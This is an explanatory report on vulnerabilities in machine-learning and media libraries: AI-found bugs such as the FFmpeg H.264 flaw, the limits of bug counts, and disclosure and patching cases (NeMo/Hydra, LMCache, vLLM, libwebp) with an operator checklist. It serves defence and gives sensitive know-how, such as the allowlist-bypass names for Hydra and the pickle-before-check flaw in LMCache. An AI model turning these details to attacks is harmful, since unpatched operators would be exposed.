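In a forum post in *FFmpeg thanks Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for real 16-year bug fix*, nicolaasjan relays Anthropic's account that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. A test can run a line many times without giving it the one value that breaks it. According to tosanjay, other teams later found the same flaw with their own language-model tools. Their task was easier because they could know the decoder contained a flaw, but the result suggests Anthropic's model wasn't the only one that could find it.

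The evidence for other findings varies:

| Finding | Confirmation | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 31 bugs from Phoenix | maintainers confirmed 26 | 20 patches merged |
| FFmpeg, H.264 slice table | FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for working patches | patched |
| FFmpeg, other bugs in H.264, H.265 and AV1 | Anthropic's statement | some FFmpeg fixes released |
| FFmpeg, DHAV video | an outside security firm rated it "high" | no maintainer rating on Anthropic's record |

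PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement about the other codecs, made after several hundred runs of the model. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that some of the FFmpeg fixes had shipped. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes the last finding in enough detail to check. While opening a DHAV file, FFmpeg reserves 1 MiB of memory and then reads a four-byte number 16 bytes past the end of that memory, apparently because it uses a position from the file without checking it.

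Outsiders can't yet check most of the flaws that AI developers claim their systems have found. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, in its post about Mythos Preview, refers to "the 1% of bugs we are able to discuss". *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a report from Sonatype, which sells software security products, counts 60 to 65 public CVEs that credit an AI system, compared with more than 3,200 flaws that developers of such systems claim to have found but haven't disclosed. Keeping details private until a fix exists is normal, but some of the undisclosed flaws could turn out to be duplicates or harmless.

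The number of reported flaws has risen. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, the research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 severe CVEs from 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The increase began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the timing alone doesn't show how many of these flaws AI systems found. People still receive credit for finding serious flaws. Ubuntu's *USN-8047-1* (2026) credits Yarden Porat with finding a flaw in how Pillow handles PSD images that could let an attacker crash a program or possibly run their own code, and it doesn't mention AI.

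### Why a bug count doesn't measure security

Raw crash counts can greatly exaggerate the number of bugs. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested tools that alter existing models, for example by adding or removing layers, and compare the results across frameworks. One tool, COMET, reported 320 crashes, but inspection left only six distinct defects, of which developers confirmed three and fixed one. Some altered models crash because they are invalid rather than because of a bug in the framework.

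Mu and colleagues also checked what had happened to bugs from the tools' original studies. The next table adds the newer tools for comparison:

| Tool | Bugs reported | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON | 24 | 7 |
| AUDEE | 26 | 16 |
| COMET, original study | 28 | 20 |
| FUEL | 104 | 93 |
| Phoenix | 31 | 26 |

The newer tools have higher confirmation rates, but these partly reflect how carefully researchers filtered their findings before reporting them. Confirmation also doesn't guarantee a fix. Developers confirmed 16 of the 19 crashes that Zou and colleagues reported, but had fixed only two.

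Developers often gave low priority to defects that seemed far from real use. Mu and colleagues sampled 3,000 high-priority reports, 1,000 each from PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, to find out what developers considered important. Crashes were the largest group, and poor management of memory, GPUs and similar resources was the most common specific problem, at 13%. The model-altering tools were especially weak at finding performance problems during training.

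Even a confirmed, important bug may not affect security. The 31 bugs Phoenix found include misleading diagnostic information and inefficient algorithms, which most attackers couldn't use. One out-of-bounds write in an image decoder can matter more for security than all of these.

The number of known bugs in a library also depends on how hard people have searched. A library with 50 known bugs may be safer than one with five if nobody has examined the second. Likewise, a tool that finds nothing may have missed flaws. Fort, of the security company AISLE, says that Mythos found one genuine flaw, of low severity, in the download tool cURL. After the developers fixed it, AISLE's own system found six more that received CVEs. AISLE benefits from the comparison, but it had the harder task of searching code that Mythos had already checked.

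The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many bugs remain undiscovered. Phoenix found one of the fuzzers' 20 bugs, or 5%. If it also found 5% of all the bugs in PyTorch, the 31 it found would imply a total of about 620. That estimate is probably too high for the kinds of bug these tools look for, because Phoenix and the fuzzers are good at finding different bugs and so overlap less than they would by chance. It also rests on a single shared bug and leaves out flaws that neither method can detect.

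### Finding an image-scaling flaw with a fuzzer

These methods normally miss the image-scaling flaw. A resizer that skips most pixels doesn't crash or read outside its memory, and its output is correct according to its documentation. Comparing results from a CPU and a GPU, or from eager and compiled mode, won't reveal the flaw if both skip the same pixels.

Comparing libraries could reveal the flaw. For the altered row of 12 pixels from the section on image scaling, OpenCV's bilinear method gives 20 in the middle and Pillow's gives 110. However, the two libraries define bilinear resizing differently, so a developer might dismiss the difference as expected. The difference is even easier to overlook in ordinary photographs, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and skipping some changes little.

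A fuzzer can find the flaw if the tester turns the missing security property into a check. The property here is that every input column should affect the output. The `column_weights` function from the section on testing resizers measures this, so one line is enough:

```python
assert column_weights(resize, n, m).sum(axis=1).min() > 0
```

The fuzzer can then vary the input size n and the output size m like any other arguments. For example, when n is 90 and m is 10, a bilinear resizer with a fixed width of two pixels fails the test, while area averaging passes. The Maryland researchers used the same idea in their face-detector experiment.

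## Reporting a flaw and getting the fix installed

A flaw stays dangerous until the machines that run the library have a corrected copy. The finder, the maintainers, the people who build packages and the operators all have work to do before then, and a delay by any of them leaves users exposed for longer.

### From private report to release

A flaw in a well-run project usually goes through these steps:

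1. The finder reports it privately, with the smallest failing input, the library version, the hardware and an explanation of how an outsider could supply that input.
2. The maintainers reproduce the failure on a current version.
3. They decide whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug.
4. They write a patch and a *regression test*, which fails on the old code and passes on the new.
5. They obtain a CVE identifier and write an advisory listing the affected versions, the fixed version and any temporary protection.
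6. They release the fixed version and publish the advisory at about the same time, because attackers can compare the old and new code to work out the flaw.
7. Packagers rebuild whatever contains a copy of the library.
8. Operators install the new version and restart their programs.

A flaw in NeMo, Nvidia's framework for building AI models, shows why a patch and its test need care. NeMo model files contain a configuration, which NeMo passed to Hydra, a library that creates Python objects from configurations. An entry called `_target_` names the class to create. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, discovered that Hydra also accepted the name of any function, so a model file could name `exec` and supply Python code for it to run.

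Nvidia's fix first checks that the name begins with an approved package. This isn't enough, because `nemo.core.classes.common.os.system` begins with NeMo's own name but leads to Python's function for running operating-system commands. NeMo therefore also imports the object and checks which module it really comes from. A regression test for the fix should include both kinds of name, as in this sketch:

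```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("target", [
    "builtins.print",
    "nemo.core.classes.common.os.getcwd",
])
def test_rejects_functions(target):
    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        safe_instantiate({"_target_": target})
```

If the test fails, both functions run, but they are harmless. Another test should load an ordinary model, since a loader that rejected every file would also pass this one.

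Hydra's developers added a list of forbidden names, but an attacker can get around it by reaching a forbidden function through another module, as in `enum.bltns.eval`. Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on the list alone, and no release had included the list by January 2026. Each library that used Hydra this way therefore needed its own fix. Unit 42 counted more than 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of those libraries used Hydra in some way.

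### Three fixes within four months

Unit 42 found the same mistake in Salesforce's time-series forecasting library, Uni2TS, and in FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Both use safetensors files, but the attack works through the settings that come with the weights.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Unit 42 notifies the developers |
| June 2025 | FlexTok's developers update their code |
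| 31 July 2025 | Salesforce fixes Uni2TS |
| End of July 2025 | all three libraries have fixes, including NeMo 2.3.2 |
| December 2025 | Unit 42 still knows of no malicious files that use the flaws |

The July date for NeMo comes from TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*, because Unit 42 gives only the version number. The fixes took at most about four months, but the NeMo flaw had apparently existed since at least 2020.

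Users may have learned of the fixes long after their release. The 2026 in Salesforce's identifier, CVE-2026-22584, suggests that the public record appeared at least five months after the fix. Unit 42 lists no CVE for FlexTok, so a scanner that matches only CVE records might never flag an old copy. Unit 42 reports that the severity of Salesforce's flaw is rated "High", while TechRadar gives it a score of 9.8, which is critical.

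The absence of known attacks is reassuring, but it is limited evidence that none occurred. According to Unit 42, Hugging Face didn't make the contents of these settings easy to inspect and didn't flag such files as potentially unsafe, so an attack could have gone unnoticed.

### Deciding what counts as a vulnerability

Maintainers often agree that a bug exists but dispute whether it is a security flaw. Under TensorFlow's security policy, a bug is a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use that the policy describes as safe. The same test, whether the software failed to do what its developers promised users, helps explain other projects' decisions.

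A program that crashes by requesting an absurd output size usually harms only itself, which is a good reason to call the crash an ordinary bug. TensorFlow's developers nevertheless published an advisory for the `tf.image.resize` crash described earlier. In OpenCV, a bad argument need not stop a service, because the library's usual check, `CV_Assert`, raises an exception that the calling program can handle. A crash is easier to classify as a vulnerability when a remote user supplies the argument, as can happen with vLLM. Before version 0.30.0, one request with a malformed `cache_salt` value could crash some vLLM servers, and the developers treated this as a vulnerability with a score of 6.5.

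TensorFlow's and PyTorch's security policies describe models as programs and advise users to isolate untrusted ones, so a model that runs code doesn't by itself count as a flaw in the library. PyTorch's developers still fixed CVE-2025-32434 as a vulnerability, because their documentation had presented `weights_only=True` as safe. A harmful model for OpenCV is more likely to exploit a memory error, because OpenCV reads formats such as ONNX without rebuilding Python objects from them.

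FlexTok's developers restricted which classes a file could name and added a warning to load models only from trusted sources. Unit 42 points out that nothing had previously indicated that files for these three libraries could be dangerous.

Under TensorFlow's and PyTorch's security policies, the libraries' distributed computing features are meant only for internal networks. vLLM's documentation likewise requires operators to protect the connections between machines. Maintainers can argue that a private network already keeps outsiders away, so authenticating every message would add delay but little protection.

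According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, operators could give vLLM a private address for transferring data between machines, but PyTorch's connection service listened on every network interface instead of only that address. Anyone who reached vLLM's transfer service could run code by sending it malicious data. vLLM's developers accepted this as a vulnerability (CVE-2025-47277) because operators who had followed the instructions were still exposed.

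#### Why image scaling may get no CVE

The image-scaling attack harms integrity because it lets an outsider choose the image the model receives. However, a resizer with a fixed kernel computes exactly what its documentation describes, so a maintainer can reasonably answer that the application's developer chose an unsuitable method, especially when the same library offers area averaging or antialiasing.

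A wrong result can receive a CVE when it contradicts the library's own definition, as with CVE-2025-46148, the PyTorch compiler flaw that FUEL found. By contrast, two resizers that give different results may both be correct.

CVE records also work best for flaws that begin in one version and end in another. If OpenCV's bilinear method had a record, no upgrade would clear it unless the developers changed the method's results for every existing program. A CVE would make more sense for a particular application, such as a moderation service that promises to check the picture people see. Until someone assigns one, scanners won't find the problem, and operators have to track it themselves.

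### How report volume affects maintainers

Every report takes time to check, including those that turn out to be wrong. If a check takes two hours and one report in 20 describes a real flaw, maintainers spend 40 hours for each flaw they confirm. AI tools make plausible reports much easier to write but don't reduce the work of checking them as much.

In the best-known response, the maintainers of the download tool cURL stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 to remove an incentive for poorly researched submissions, many of them written with AI. There is less evidence about machine-learning libraries. Developers confirmed most of FUEL's bug reports but had fixed only about half, which suggests that fixing bugs can take longer than finding them, even when the reports are good.

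Some maintainers also fail to reply to reports. Orca Security reported three flaws in SGLang, a program for serving language models. Two of them let outsiders run code without logging in. The maintainers had not responded when Orca published its findings, so no official patch was available. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, now lists version 0.5.10 as the fix. Neither Orca nor CERT/CC explains why the maintainers didn't respond, so this case isn't evidence that AI-written reports overwhelmed them.

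Ignoring unfamiliar reporters would be a mistake. On 6 October 2026, one GitHub user filed six security reports about LMCache, a program that stores language models' intermediate results so that servers can reuse them. It isn't known whether the user wrote the reports with AI. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the maintainers had confirmed none of them as of 7 October. The *Lmcache* page on the vulnerability tracker vuln.today lists four CVEs published later that day that seem to match some of the claims. A CVE doesn't prove that the maintainers agree, but at least some of the reports evidently deserved attention.

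### LMCache, a flaw made public before its fix

JFrog disclosed a more thoroughly documented LMCache flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026. In multiprocess mode, LMCache runs as a separate server that exchanges messages with the machines running the model. One type of message contained pickled data, which the server unpacked before checking the message's type, so a single message could run an attacker's code. The server required no login, and in the project's official container images it ran as root, with full control of the container.

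The Hacker News reports that the flaw affected versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 and test versions of 0.5.6, and that no fixed version existed that day. LMCache had not published an advisory either. JFrog gave the flaw a score of 9.8, but only for servers that other machines can reach. By default, the multiprocess server accepts connections only from its own machine.

Because of that default, the maintainers can argue that operators create the danger themselves. But LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, makes the server listen on every network interface, so an operator who copied the example would have exposed the server.

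It is unclear whether LMCache has fixed CVE-2026-105192. LMCache released version 0.5.7.post1 on 12 November, and vuln.today now marks the flaw as patched but doesn't name a fixed version. The new release may not contain the fix. Before removing any temporary protection, operators should look for the flaw's identifier in LMCache's release notes or confirm that the server no longer unpickles network messages.

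#### The same mistake in other projects

Developers had known about this mistake for a year before LMCache 0.3.9 appeared. Meta fixed it in October 2024 in its framework for running Llama models. Oligo Security then found nearly identical code in several other projects, and in at least a few cases the developers had copied it directly. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) gives the position that November:

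| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | fixed |
| vLLM | flaw left in place, but a newer engine became the default |
| SGLang | incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | no fix |

A fix in the original project doesn't reach code that someone has copied and edited. Package managers don't record that the two files are related, so someone has to search each project for the same pattern. Operators also need to read the advisory as well as check the version number. After vLLM's response, for example, anyone who deliberately switched back to the old engine would have reintroduced the flaw.

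### Why a released fix may not reach users

#### Copies inside other packages

Many Python packages, such as OpenCV's, include compiled copies of other libraries, such as FFmpeg. In September 2023, Google fixed a flaw that attackers were already exploiting in libwebp, the usual library for WebP images (CVE-2023-4863). When decompressing some malformed images, libwebp reserved too little memory for the tables it needed, then wrote past the end of that memory.

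On a Linux server with Pillow installed from PyPI, Python's public package index, updating the system's libwebp did not fix Pillow, which used the copy inside its own package. The operator needed Pillow 10.0.1, whose packages contained libwebp 1.3.2. OpenCV's Python package had another copy and needed its own update. Google had first described the flaw as one in its Chrome browser, so someone searching the records for libwebp or Pillow could easily have missed it.

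An outdated copy of a library can be hidden several layers deep in a package. Chainguard's *CGA-c697-gf75-m4jf* describes an LMCache container package in which the main copy of aiohttp, a networking library, already had a fix. The package also contained Ray, a system for distributing work among machines, which included an older aiohttp. One of Ray's components loaded the old copy first, so checking only the main copy would have wrongly suggested that the package was fixed.

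#### Pinned versions and old containers

A project that lists `Pillow==9.5.0` among its requirements won't install 10.0.1 until someone changes that line. Upgrading can also break the program, because Pillow 10 removed several old names that existing code used. Maintainers can make this easier by also fixing older release series, as TensorFlow's developers did in 2021, but each additional series requires more testing.

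Pinning also protects users from malicious new releases. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many language-model services. An installation pinned to an earlier version would not have updated to them automatically. The sensible compromise is to pin exact versions, review them regularly, and have a quick way to change one when a serious advisory appears.

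A container image is a stored copy of a program and its libraries. If the image is rebuilt with the same pinned library versions, it will still have the flaw. Even after rebuilding it with the fixed version, operators have to replace any containers already running from the old image.

#### Model files that stay in circulation

Fixing a loader doesn't remove dangerous models from other people's projects. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, then looked for packages, fine-tuned versions and public demonstrations that used the models.

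| Where the models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned versions | 136 | 419 further models |
| Hugging Face demonstrations | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One sentiment classifier appeared in 449 repositories and had 24 fine-tuned versions. Only four of those versions had moved to safetensors, and the other 20 kept the older format. Removing or replacing the original classifier would not change those 20.

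The researchers then examined 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. None of the usage patterns they extracted included code that checked a model's origin or compared its hash with a known value. They also identified 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported danger. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no relevant protection. In another 261, the function offered protection, but the programmer had omitted or disabled it. The remaining 20 involved Keras or TensorFlow models with suspicious operations.

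These figures measure possible exposure, and the true danger is probably smaller. Nguyen and colleagues note that a reference in code doesn't prove anyone runs it. The most referenced model is a small test model from Hugging Face itself. Protect AI's scanner also flags some harmless files, as the earlier study of model loading found.

Some of the 553 cases may also be safe with a current library. The researchers counted calls that didn't set `weights_only` or Keras's `safe_mode`, but current versions of PyTorch and Keras turn these protections on by default. The same line of code can therefore be dangerous on a machine pinned to an old version of PyTorch and safe after an upgrade. But the search also missed private projects and programs that assemble a model's name while running.

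### An operator's checklist

**Make an inventory.** The list should cover Python packages, the native libraries inside them, container images and model files. It should also include copies inside other products. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* warns that LiteLLM is embedded in many platforms, so a company may be running it without having installed it. For libwebp in Pillow, this check has to run inside the production container:

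```python
from PIL import features
print(features.version("webp"))
```

Pillow's own packages contain the fix for CVE-2023-4863 if they include libwebp 1.3.2 or later. A Linux distribution may add the fix without changing libwebp's main version number, so anyone who sees a lower number there needs to check the distribution's security records.

Operators can check whether an attacker can reach a flaw on each system and fix the more exposed systems first. Some flaws need a particular option or package, as CVE-2026-4372 in Transformers needed `kernels`. Operators should reconsider the order when new flaws appear. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes a LiteLLM flaw that let anyone with a valid key run commands on the server. A separate flaw in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses, let attackers exploit the LiteLLM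 flaw without a key. An operator who had postponed the upgrade because only colleagues had keys would then have been exposed.

**Operators need a version that fixes all known flaws.** LiteLLM 1.83.7 fixed the flaw in the last paragraph, but fixing two others required 1.83.9. Records can also change after an operator has acted on them. vuln.today lists a minor LMCache flaw, CVE-2026-10813, as affecting versions up to 0.4.6. OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026), modified in late October, extends the affected range to 0.5.4 and gives 0.5.5 as the fix, so an operator who had upgraded to 0.5.0 would have had to upgrade again.

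**Operators can isolate systems that they can't upgrade yet.** For LMCache, JFrog recommends limiting access to the server's port to the local machine or a trusted network. A firewall helps, but any machine it allows to connect can still run code on the server. The isolation also has to cover every port. In version 0.5.5, LMCache's separate administration server listened on all network interfaces by default, so restricting only the port for model data would have left the administration server exposed.

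Help Net Security lists three protective steps for LiteLLM: blocking the two vulnerable addresses, restricting network access, and replacing the passwords and keys stored on the server. Acting quickly matters once attackers have a working method. The LiteLLM flaw became public in April 2026, and by early June CISA had confirmed attacks and given US federal civilian agencies until 22 June to act.

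The operator should test the fix where the program runs, first confirming the versions inside the running container and then sending the harmless version of the attack to an isolated copy. The old version should fail this test and the new one should pass. If the operator tests only the new version, a pass may just mean that the test never reached the faulty code. To check the firewall, the operator should try to connect from a machine that shouldn't have access, because a connection from the server itself will succeed even when the firewall works.

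An operator can't tell from an upgrade whether someone broke in earlier, and JFrog's LMCache advisory describes no way to check. If the server was open to untrusted machines, the operator should rebuild it from a clean image and replace every password and key the server could read.
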